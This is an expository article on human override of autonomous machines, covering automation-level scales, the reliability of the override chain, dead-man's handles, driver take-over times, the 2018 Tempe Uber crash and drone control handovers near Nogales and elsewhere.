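# Human override of autonomous systems: who holds it, how it fails, and what happens when the command channel is lost

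## What an override is and the steps it depends on

An override is a human command that stops, redirects or replaces what an autonomous system is doing. Examples include a pilot disconnecting an autopilot, a ground controller ordering a drone to turn back, and a factory worker pressing the emergency stop button beside a robot arm. Engineers and regulators often justify an autonomous machine partly on the grounds that a person will step in if it goes wrong. Research on when a person can actually do so draws on railway and aviation engineering, the psychology of monitoring, law and, more recently, the theory of computer programs that might resist a shutdown.

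### Autonomy and supervision

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine works without outside help, as when a Roomba vacuums a room unassisted. Self-directedness is the degree to which a machine is free from outside control. The paper's example is a Mars rover, which had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. An override limits self-directedness without reducing self-sufficiency, so a machine that needs no help with its work may still stop as soon as a person orders it to.

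Autonomy is also relative to a task. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by the US military's research agency, had to navigate a set course, but that did not make them able to fetch groceries. Johnson and colleagues remark that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough, so a buyer cannot tell from the label "fully autonomous" whether he can stop the machine.

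In supervision, or supervisory control, a person hands a task to a machine, watches it, and occasionally steps in. The operator is whoever is supervising at that moment, on board or far away. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. For many of these operators, the override is one of the rarest actions in the job and also the most important.

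Override authority means both the right to give such a command and the practical ability to make it take precedence. A night guard who is allowed to stop a conveyor but has no key to the control panel lacks this authority, as does a trespasser who can unplug the conveyor but has no right to. An ordinary instruction, such as a new destination at the end of a trip, is not an override. Neither is a stop that the machine makes by itself because no valid command has reached it. This is fallback behaviour, which engineers have to design separately.

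### Approving, vetoing and stopping

A driverless mower might cut the grass in a town park while a keeper sits in a hut with a screen and a few buttons. A radio link connects the hut to the mower.

The town could require approval, so that the mower proposes a strip of grass and does not start until the keeper agrees. It could give the keeper only a veto, so that the mower shows the next strip on the screen and starts on it after ten seconds unless she refuses. Or it could give her only a stop button. The mower then picks its own strips, and she can halt it only once it is moving.

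If the keeper falls asleep, a mower that needs her approval stands still, while one that she can only veto or stop keeps cutting. The veto's one advantage over the stop button is that it lets her prevent an action instead of cutting it short. This matters a great deal when the harm happens all at once, but hardly at all when it builds up slowly. Approval takes the most labour, and a keeper who approves four hundred strips a day may well stop looking at them. Her approval then gives less protection than an attentive colleague's veto, even though approval looks the safest of the three.

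Engineers usually place such arrangements on a scale of ten levels that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their purpose was modest. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The original table ran to three pages, and most readers know it in a shortened form:

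| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
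| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, approval is at level 5 and the veto is at level 6, but a bare stop button has no level of its own. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and the scale doesn't specify whether the person who receives the report can halt anything. Johnson and colleagues noticed the same gap at level 6. The fuller description of that level has the computer informing the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but stopping is not among the functions that Sheridan and Verplank listed (requesting options, selecting, approving, starting, telling and so on).

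They raise other objections that bear on override. The scale is laid out as a ladder, but a computer that only narrows the options at level 3 may hold most of the power if the person has no other way of finding out what the options were. The table's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied it to whole systems and teams. In defence of the scale, *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that its inventors never intended it to guide design. Shneiderman (2020) departs from the scale more sharply by treating the amounts of automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both. That seems the better picture for override, since fitting a good stop button to the mower doesn't reduce its ability to mow.

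### Six steps from trouble to safety

The mower is heading down a bank above the pond, towards a hosepipe lying across the grass. Six things have to happen for the keeper's stop button to help.

1. Someone notices. The keeper has to be looking at the screen, and the hose has to show up in the picture.
2. Someone decides. She has to conclude that the mower will not steer round the hose by itself, and that stopping it is worth the trouble, while there is still time for a stop to help.
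3. That person has authority. The town's rules have to allow her to stop the mower, and the console has to accept her login, not just the contractor's.
4. The command arrives. The radio signal has to get past the trees, on a command link (the two-way connection that carries orders out and reports back) that is working at that moment.
5. The machine carries it out. A relay that has stuck shut would keep the blades turning whatever the receiver picked up.
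6. The resulting state is safe. If the mower's brakes need power, and the stop command cuts the power, the mower rolls down the bank into the pond.

If any of the first five steps fails, the mower keeps going, so these failures look much the same from outside. If the sixth fails, the override has worked as designed but the outcome is still bad. Halting is safe for a mower on level ground, but an aircraft in flight cannot halt.

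The first steps depend on people, and engineers tend to take them for granted. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly describe the person who stands by and intervenes when problems arise as a "safety function", like a relief valve. They accept that this arrangement can work and has a long history, but say that anyone who relies on it must justify the claim that the person will perform reliably, which discussions of autonomous systems often fail to do. They criticise the use of "It's ok, the operator will prevent that" as an answer to every hazard.

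### The arithmetic of the chain

Call the six events E1 to E6. The probability that all of them happen is

P(E1 and E2 and … and E6) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × P(E3 | E1, E2) × … × P(E6 | E1, …, E5)

where the upright bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step has succeeded. The formula is a rule of probability, and it holds however the steps affect one another.

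If each of the six factors is 0.99, their product is about 0.94, so the override fails about once in seventeen attempts. If each is 0.95, the product is about 0.74, and the override fails more than once in four attempts. For the whole chain to reach 0.99, each step would have to reach about 0.998. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a long chain needs much more reliable steps than a short one to achieve the same overall reliability.

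The chain can't be more reliable than its least reliable step, so improving that step usually helps most. Suppose five steps each work 99 per cent of the time, but the keeper notices trouble only 70 per cent of the time. The whole chain then works about 67 per cent of the time. Improving the radio from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point, while improving the keeper's detection rate from 70 to 80 per cent adds more than nine.

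The words "given that" matter because an engineer who tests each part separately gets six reliabilities, and multiplying them gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. Suppose the same radio carries the picture to the hut and the stop command back, it works 95 per cent of the time, and nothing else can go wrong with either step. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The actual chance that both steps work is 0.95, because a keeper who can see the picture already has a working radio. The engineer has counted one fault twice, which here makes the estimate too cautious.

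Suppose that water in the electronics causes half of the cases where the mower strays off course, and that it also stops the receiver from working. In tests on dry days, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 94 per cent of the time. In real emergencies, the chain succeeds only about 47 per cent of the time, because in half of them the command cannot get through. A second stop button on the same receiver would not help. This is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that their designers assumed to be independent.

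One objection to the whole calculation is that it treats the keeper as a component with a failure rate. Alexander and colleagues reject the view of operators as procedure-following machines; following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement, and some researchers hold that safety in complex systems rests on improvisation that no procedure covers. A keeper whose button does nothing may run out of the hut and drag the hose away. The calculation gives the chance that one particular route works and omits others that a resourceful person might find, though the number of these falls quickly when the machine is fast or far away.

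### The dead-man's handle

Railways faced an early version of this problem, in which the likely failure was the driver's. Steam engines also carried a fireman, but electric traction made him unnecessary at the end of the nineteenth century and left the driver alone in the cab, according to *What is the dead man's handle?* in the magazine How It Works. This meant nobody would notice if the driver collapsed.

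The Interborough Rapid Transit Company's *Electrical and Automatic Air Brake Equipment Instructions* (1904), a manual for crews on the New York subway, described the remedy in detail. The trains had an automatic air brake. A pipe along the whole train held compressed air, usually at seventy pounds of pressure, and any drop in that pressure put the brakes on. The motorman had to hold down a button on top of the controller handle, which kept an electrical switch and an air valve closed against their springs. When he let go, the switch opened and cut the current to the motors, and the valve opened and let air out of the pipe, which applied the brakes on every car. The only exception was when the reverse handle was in its middle position.

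This is fallback behaviour more than an override, since nobody orders the stop. It removes most of the six steps. Nobody has to notice the collapse, decide what to do about it or hold any authority, because the collapse itself triggers the stop. This differs from the wet mower, where the fault that caused the danger also blocked the remedy.

It worked in April 2010 on the G line in Queens. Newman (2010) reported in the *New York Times* that a crowded train stopped before it had fully left the station, and the conductor walked forward and found the operator unconscious. The operator died, apparently of a heart attack, but nobody else on the train was hurt. Several transit officials and subway experts told Newman they had never heard of another case.

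The device can brake a train when the driver is fit or, worse, fail to brake it when the driver is incapacitated. During one railway strike, volunteer drivers let the button up by mistake and threw their passengers out of their seats, according to a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. In January 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. The train derailed at speed on a curve, and seven people died, including the driver. The pedal detected only weight, which its designers had treated as evidence that the driver was conscious. Many railways now require the driver to repeat an action instead. On the locomotives that Rail Cargo describes in *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*, the driver must briefly release the pedal or press a lever every 30 seconds.

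### Meaningful human control

A hand on the controls is poor evidence that a person is in charge. This idea underlies the term "meaningful human control", which Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, trace to the debate on autonomous weapons and to a 2015 call to ban offensive weapons beyond such control. They apply the term to cars and distinguish it from operational control, which they define as the ability to work the vehicle's steering, brakes and other actuators. They interpret accident analyses as showing that a driver can have operational control and still lack meaningful control in an emergency, even where the manufacturer and the law expect her to take over, partly because the time people need to do so varies so widely.

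The idea depends on two conditions, tracking and tracing, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, from one passenger's wish for a smooth ride to society's interest in not injuring people. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and that they may be held morally responsible for what it does.

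Suppose the park keeper has a working stop button, but nobody has told her that the mower cannot detect small children. She sees a toddler on the grass, assumes the mower will stop, and does not press the button. All the equipment worked, but she did not know she needed to press it. On this account she was never properly in control, though the town might well blame her afterwards. Calvert and colleagues object to organisations assigning this kind of nominal responsibility to people who could not reasonably have carried it.

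Checking these conditions is much harder than checking that a radio works. Calvert and colleagues call meaningful human control a control philosophy, not an operational theory, and no instrument measures how well a keeper understands her mower. Because the conditions apply to the system as a whole, a vehicle could also satisfy them with nobody at the controls, provided that its behaviour tracks the right reasons and a suitably informed designer is responsible for it. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can stop the machine, which needs a separate requirement.

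## Noticing the problem and acting in time

An override that comes after the harm is useless, so every step between trouble and safety has to fit into whatever time is left.

### The time budget

A supervisor can prevent the harm only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm itself. The last term on the left includes the machine's own response, because a car keeps moving for a while after the driver presses the brake.

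If a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h, or 45 mph) and its driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, make sense of the road and get a foot on the brake, the car covers 50 metres before it starts to slow. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 29 metres to stop (v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration). If a fallen tree comes into view 70 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 11 metres a second. A driver who needed only two seconds would stop just over a metre short of the tree.

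If the tree comes into view at a distance D, the time available to the driver is

(D − v²/2a) / v

which is 2.1 seconds here. At half the speed it is 6.3 seconds, three times as long, because the car needs only a quarter of the braking distance and takes twice as long to cover each of the other metres.

For a driver in the seat, t(transmit) is nearly zero, but for a remote operator the delay on the command link uses up part of the time available to intervene. That time also varies greatly between systems. A chemical plant may take many minutes to go wrong, and software can do damage for days before anyone notices.

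A veto also has a time limit. If the park keeper has ten seconds to veto the mower's next strip and looks at the screen after seven, she has three seconds left. If she needs four to see that the strip crosses a flower bed, she will notice the problem too late to veto it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

As machines improve, people tend to take longer to notice a problem and act on it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mainly about chemical and power plants, explains why. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. This is the hardest part of the job, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for it.

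Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator can raise a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Someone who has only watched the plant for years may control it like a beginner, yet she has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If she overcorrects, she can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own actions.

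The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has had no such preparation. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that it can take up to ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. That figure comes from their work with industry, not from a controlled experiment, but it suggests that understanding a plant can take much longer than pressing a button.

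Automation also makes faults harder to notice. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, leaving operators little time to act once the fault becomes visible.

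When a computer makes decisions faster than people can, using more information, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. She can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what she should judge them by. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

She argued from other researchers' studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, not from an experiment of her own, and she gave no figures for how quickly skill fades. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the plant to manual control.

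### How long drivers take

Most of the measurements come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which people took back control from an automated car. Take-over time ran from a take-over request (a signal telling the driver to resume control) or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and almost all were in driving simulators. Many experiments had about 20 participants, and a few had more than 100.

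Average response times vary widely. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In another, people took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, but they were watching a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. Calvert and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 26 seconds as a challenge for designing cars around human control. Part of that range probably reflects how much time drivers had rather than how fast they could respond.

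Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the effect of the time allowed:

| Time allowed | Mean take-over time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The average driver finished with time to spare in every row, but two other reviews recommended much more time than these averages. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues said 10 seconds seemed adequate.

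An average take-over time gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose, for illustration, that take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for reaction times because it has a long tail of slow ones. Half the drivers then take over within 2.5 seconds, but one in twenty needs more than 6.8 seconds and one in a hundred more than 10. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two members of the team that combined the 129 studies, warns that its data are averages, that individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

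In all of Zhang and colleagues' analyses, drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone, if another task occupied their eyes, if the situation was less urgent, or if they had not already been through a take-over in the same experiment. They also took longer if the request was purely visual, or if there was no request at all, than if they heard or felt one. Age had no consistent effect. Conditions with a longer average time also tended to have a wider spread, so a distracting task probably delays the slowest drivers more than the average one.

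Taking over may be harder on real roads than these experiments suggest. Volunteers in these studies have good reason to expect a take-over, whereas a commuter may go months without needing to intervene. Take-over time also ends at the first movement of the controls, so a driver who swerves into the next lane can still record a short time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber was testing the car, and an Uber employee in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*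 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car and software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an "other" (unknown) object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Looking down |
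| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer round; it suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
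| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Steers left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The changing classifications mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it put the object in a new category. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

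Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Because of the limit on how fast braking could increase, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds were left when the software detected the emergency.

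Uber was relying on the operator to take over during that second, but no sound or light signalled that it had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres before the alert. She then had 0.2 seconds to react, while people in the stop-sign experiment needed an average of 0.87 seconds. She reacted quickly once she saw the road, steering about one second after looking up, so almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem.

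The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) away. In tests at the site, it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. The distance formula above gives slightly more time, about 2.6 and 4.2 seconds. Both sets of estimates are close to the average take-over times in the simulator studies, although an operator watching the road with her foot above the brake should be faster than most of those participants. She might not have needed to stop completely. According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, police calculated that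 Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car.

It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the operator. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. But the NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the poor monitoring that tends to follow when a system rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars about five months earlier, and it seldom checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its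 phone rule. Because Uber found so many violations in so few checks, her behaviour looks like a predictable result of the job, even though she also broke a clear rule.

### Extending the budget

Carmakers can reply that alerts, driver monitoring and training give people more time or help them use it better. The evidence is strongest for alerts. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links take-over alerts to a 64.7 per cent reduction in take-over time. It links head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, to a 14.8 per cent reduction. If the reduction for alerts applied to the driver who needed 2.5 seconds, she would need about 0.9, and the car would travel 18 metres instead of 50 before braking.

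An alert helps only if the machine detects the danger early enough. Uber's software did not, but the Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking system. Uber had switched that system off during autonomous driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. The NTSB reports that the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator would then have had just under a second and a half to start braking in time to stop, which is feasible for someone who is ready but too short for many distracted drivers. Even if she had not responded, the automatic brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

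Adding more alarms can make things worse. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse the operator, and Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an accident in which operators faced too many alarms and too much work.

Driver monitoring is meant to speed up detection, the stage at which the Tempe operator lost most of her time. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said this change and the return of a second operator began to address the problem, but it gave no measurement of their effect. The operator's own record allows a rough estimate. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and a monitor set to three seconds would have caught only the seven glances that lasted at least that long. During her final glance, it would have sounded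 about three seconds before impact. She would then have had just under two seconds to start braking, which might well have been enough to save Herzberg, though with little margin.

Training can help people decide and act faster. Drivers in the simulator studies were faster once they had experienced a take-over. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument, holding that training and procedures try to suppress variability in human performance but also depend on it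 to work. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, which included dummy pedestrians on a closed course, but it could not help her while she was looking at her phone.

Slowing the vehicle gives the operator more time to act. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph instead of 45. At that speed, the 243 feet of straight road in Tempe would have given an operator about 6 seconds to start braking instead of 2.6. The lower speed may be acceptable in a test, but a car limited to it would be hard to sell.

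Bainbridge did not think any of this was enough for failures that develop within a few seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, and thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. After the crash, Uber moved in this direction by removing the one-second delay, allowing its software to brake hard even when it could only soften an impact, and leaving Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed Herzberg. Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash when they ran the simulation.

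## Which people hold the authority to override

A person who notices trouble in time still needs the authority to act on it. Several people and organisations usually each hold only part of that authority over an autonomous machine.

| Who | What they can usually do | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Send commands straight to the machine | The final say, if a supervisor disagrees |
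| Supervisor | Give the operator orders, or take the operator's place | Time to follow everything the operator is seeing |
| Traffic controller | Order a vehicle to change course and keep others away from it | Access to its controls |
| Owner | Ground the machine and choose who operates it | A presence at the scene |
| Manufacturer | Change the software and the controls | A say in a particular trip, unless it also runs the fleet |
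| Emergency services | Close a road or clear an area | A link to the machine |

This arrangement can leave nobody in control, put two people in control at once, or lead to a bad handover. A 2006 drone crash in Arizona began with a bad handover and ended with nobody in control.

### The handover near Nogales

At about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B unmanned aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, on the Mexican border. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft had a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan and could stay airborne for more than 30 hours. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned it and was using it to watch the border. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the head of CBP, describes what went wrong.

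The control station, at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. The pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console if his own failed. Both consoles had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

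| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console was normally in the middle.

The pilot began a two-hour shift at 3 a.m., and his console froze soon afterwards. The checklist required him to move the camera console's lever forward before transferring control, but he did not consult it. He later told investigators that he had been in a hurry. The lever was still in the middle when he transferred control, so the aircraft received a command to close its fuel valve, and the engine stopped.

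The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. On his usual console, the main display turned engine readings red when they fell below normal, but those readings were not switched on in the camera console's main display. A lower screen showed engine faults mixed with other warnings, in no order of urgency, and the system used the same tone for every fault. The pilot could not tell whether the camera console had frozen too. It had not, and the NTSB found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

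He then shut down the ground data terminal to cut the command link, according to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. This should have put the aircraft into its lost-link routine, in which it climbs and follows a preset course until the link returns. The aircraft began the course, but with its engine stopped it could only glide downwards, and it soon sank below the ground radio's line of sight. It had already switched off its satellite link to save battery power, so nobody on the ground could control it from then on. It also had no program for opening the fuel valve and restarting its engine.

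Switching control between consoles had already stopped an engine before the Nogales crash. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew cut off the fuel to an Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft, in much the same way, but restarted the engine. One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would delay an urgent handover by the second or two it takes to move a lever, which seems acceptable if it keeps the engine running. The NTSB could not judge whether the change worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details.

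A handover can also fail when the people taking over have set up their equipment for something else. In November 2015, a US Air Force MQ-9, the military version of the Predator B, lost its starter-generator and diverted to another ground crew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate*, that crew tried to take control without calibrating its station to fly an MQ-9. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and crashed. The U.S. Air Force board named the calibration failure as the cause and the generator failure as a contributing factor. In both crashes, control passed to the new console, but a harmful setting that nobody had intended as a command also took effect.

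### Who chose the lost-link route

When an aircraft loses its link, whoever planned its lost-link route, perhaps weeks earlier, has the most influence over where it goes. At CBP, a contractor, Organizational Strategies, Inc., planned these routes, and the agency accepted them as proposed. Each route was a loop of locations and altitudes for the aircraft to follow.

The NTSB found no standard, safety-based method for choosing these routes. The planners had given too little thought to keeping the aircraft away from towns, property and valuable installations. If the link never returned, the aircraft could not land and would circle until it ran out of fuel. It would then crash somewhere along the loop, because the plan included no safe place for it to come down.

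The pilots did not fully understand the routine either. They did not know the first part of the path the aircraft would take after losing its link, or what might happen if they set the wrong altitude. One pilot entered the lost-link altitude at take-off, as the procedure required, but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of the airspace reserved for it. Flying lower would also have made the link harder to recover, because the ground radio needs a clear line of sight.

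The NTSB asked CBP to choose routes that put fewer people at risk, improve the chance of recovering the link, and lead to a safe crash zone if the link stays down. It also wanted pilots to learn what the aircraft would do after losing the link. At Nogales, the pilot gave up his authority over the aircraft, which then followed a plan that he had not made and that assumed a working engine.

### The people who were elsewhere

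Several other people had some power over the flight, and an instructor would have been the most useful. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to Werfelman, an Air Force representative was supposed to approve him before he flew for CBP. Instead, a CBP employee who was still training for that role approved him orally, on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station. The Air Force representative turned the pilot down in May, after the crash, because he had not completed some of his training.

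On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone. The instructor reached the control station soon after the pilot had cut the link and noticed that the controls were in the wrong position, but the aircraft was already too low for him to regain control. He knew how to save it, and the pilot's approval required him to be in the room. The crash is weak evidence that another layer of approval would have helped, because the existing requirement was not enforced.

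CBP's procedure was for an avionics technician to act as copilot and help with the checklist. A technician was in the room, but the pilot moved to the second console and went ahead alone. The NTSB doubted that a single pilot was enough, because an emergency can quickly overload one person. It recommended that a backup pilot be readily available on every flight.

The air traffic controller could not steer the Predator, and its battery-saving routine had turned off the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude. At about 3.40 a.m. the controller told the pilot that he had lost radar contact, and closed the airspace from the ground up to 15,000 feet. Seconds later the pilot reported that he had lost the data link, but did not mention that the aircraft had dropped below its reserved band of 14,000 to 16,000 feet. Neither declared an emergency, which would have alerted neighbouring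 control centres and other pilots. CBP had also changed some of its lost-link routes without telling the controllers, although it was supposed to share them. Closing the airspace was the one power the controller had, and using it was still sensible because it protected other aircraft without needing a command to reach the Predator.

The owner could have prevented the flight. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off. CBP and General Atomics treated this as routine and restarted the system each time. Before the last flight, a technician got both consoles working by swapping their processor cards. The system had come with very few spare parts, so he could not easily replace the suspect card, and the swap may only have moved the fault to the backup.

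Nobody outside CBP was in a strong position to object. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has limited authority over aircraft on government business, and it had temporarily waived its usual requirement for proof that the aircraft was airworthy. This left CBP to regulate its own flights, but the NTSB found that the staff supervising the manufacturer's maintenance lacked the engineering expertise to judge that work.

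### The supervisor who said too much

More senior people in the room do not always help. On 3 September 2023, a National Guard crew in Ohio was flying an MQ-9 over the Middle East by satellite. Its starter-generator failed as it was returning to a ground crew in Africa that was to land it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* summarises the findings of the Air Force's accident investigation board.

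The MQ-9 has a second source of electricity that keeps its essential flight systems running, so it could still have flown to Africa. The satellite link was on battery power and would soon go dead. Before then, the crew only had to set the aircraft's emergency mission to take it back to the ground crew in Africa.

The inexperienced pilot identified the fault correctly but made many errors with the checklist and calculated the remaining flying time as though both sources of electricity had failed. The operations supervisor then told the pilot to try resetting the generator, a step meant only for an aircraft the crew had judged unrecoverable. This made everyone less certain about what was wrong.

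The crew decided to crash-land at a forward base. The supervisor ordered the pilot to climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft so much that it might not reach the base on its remaining power. The crew then decided to ditch it in the sea near an American ship, and the pilot put it into a holding pattern there. The battery ran out and the crew lost the link. Nobody had set an emergency mission, so the $26.1 million aircraft circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

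The board blamed both of them. It found that the supervisor "provided excessive advice and direction" and had not followed the checklist correctly either, despite being qualified to evaluate other pilots. Only the supervisor was speaking to the ground crew in Africa and the regional air operations centre, so the crew and the centre both received the confused version of events.

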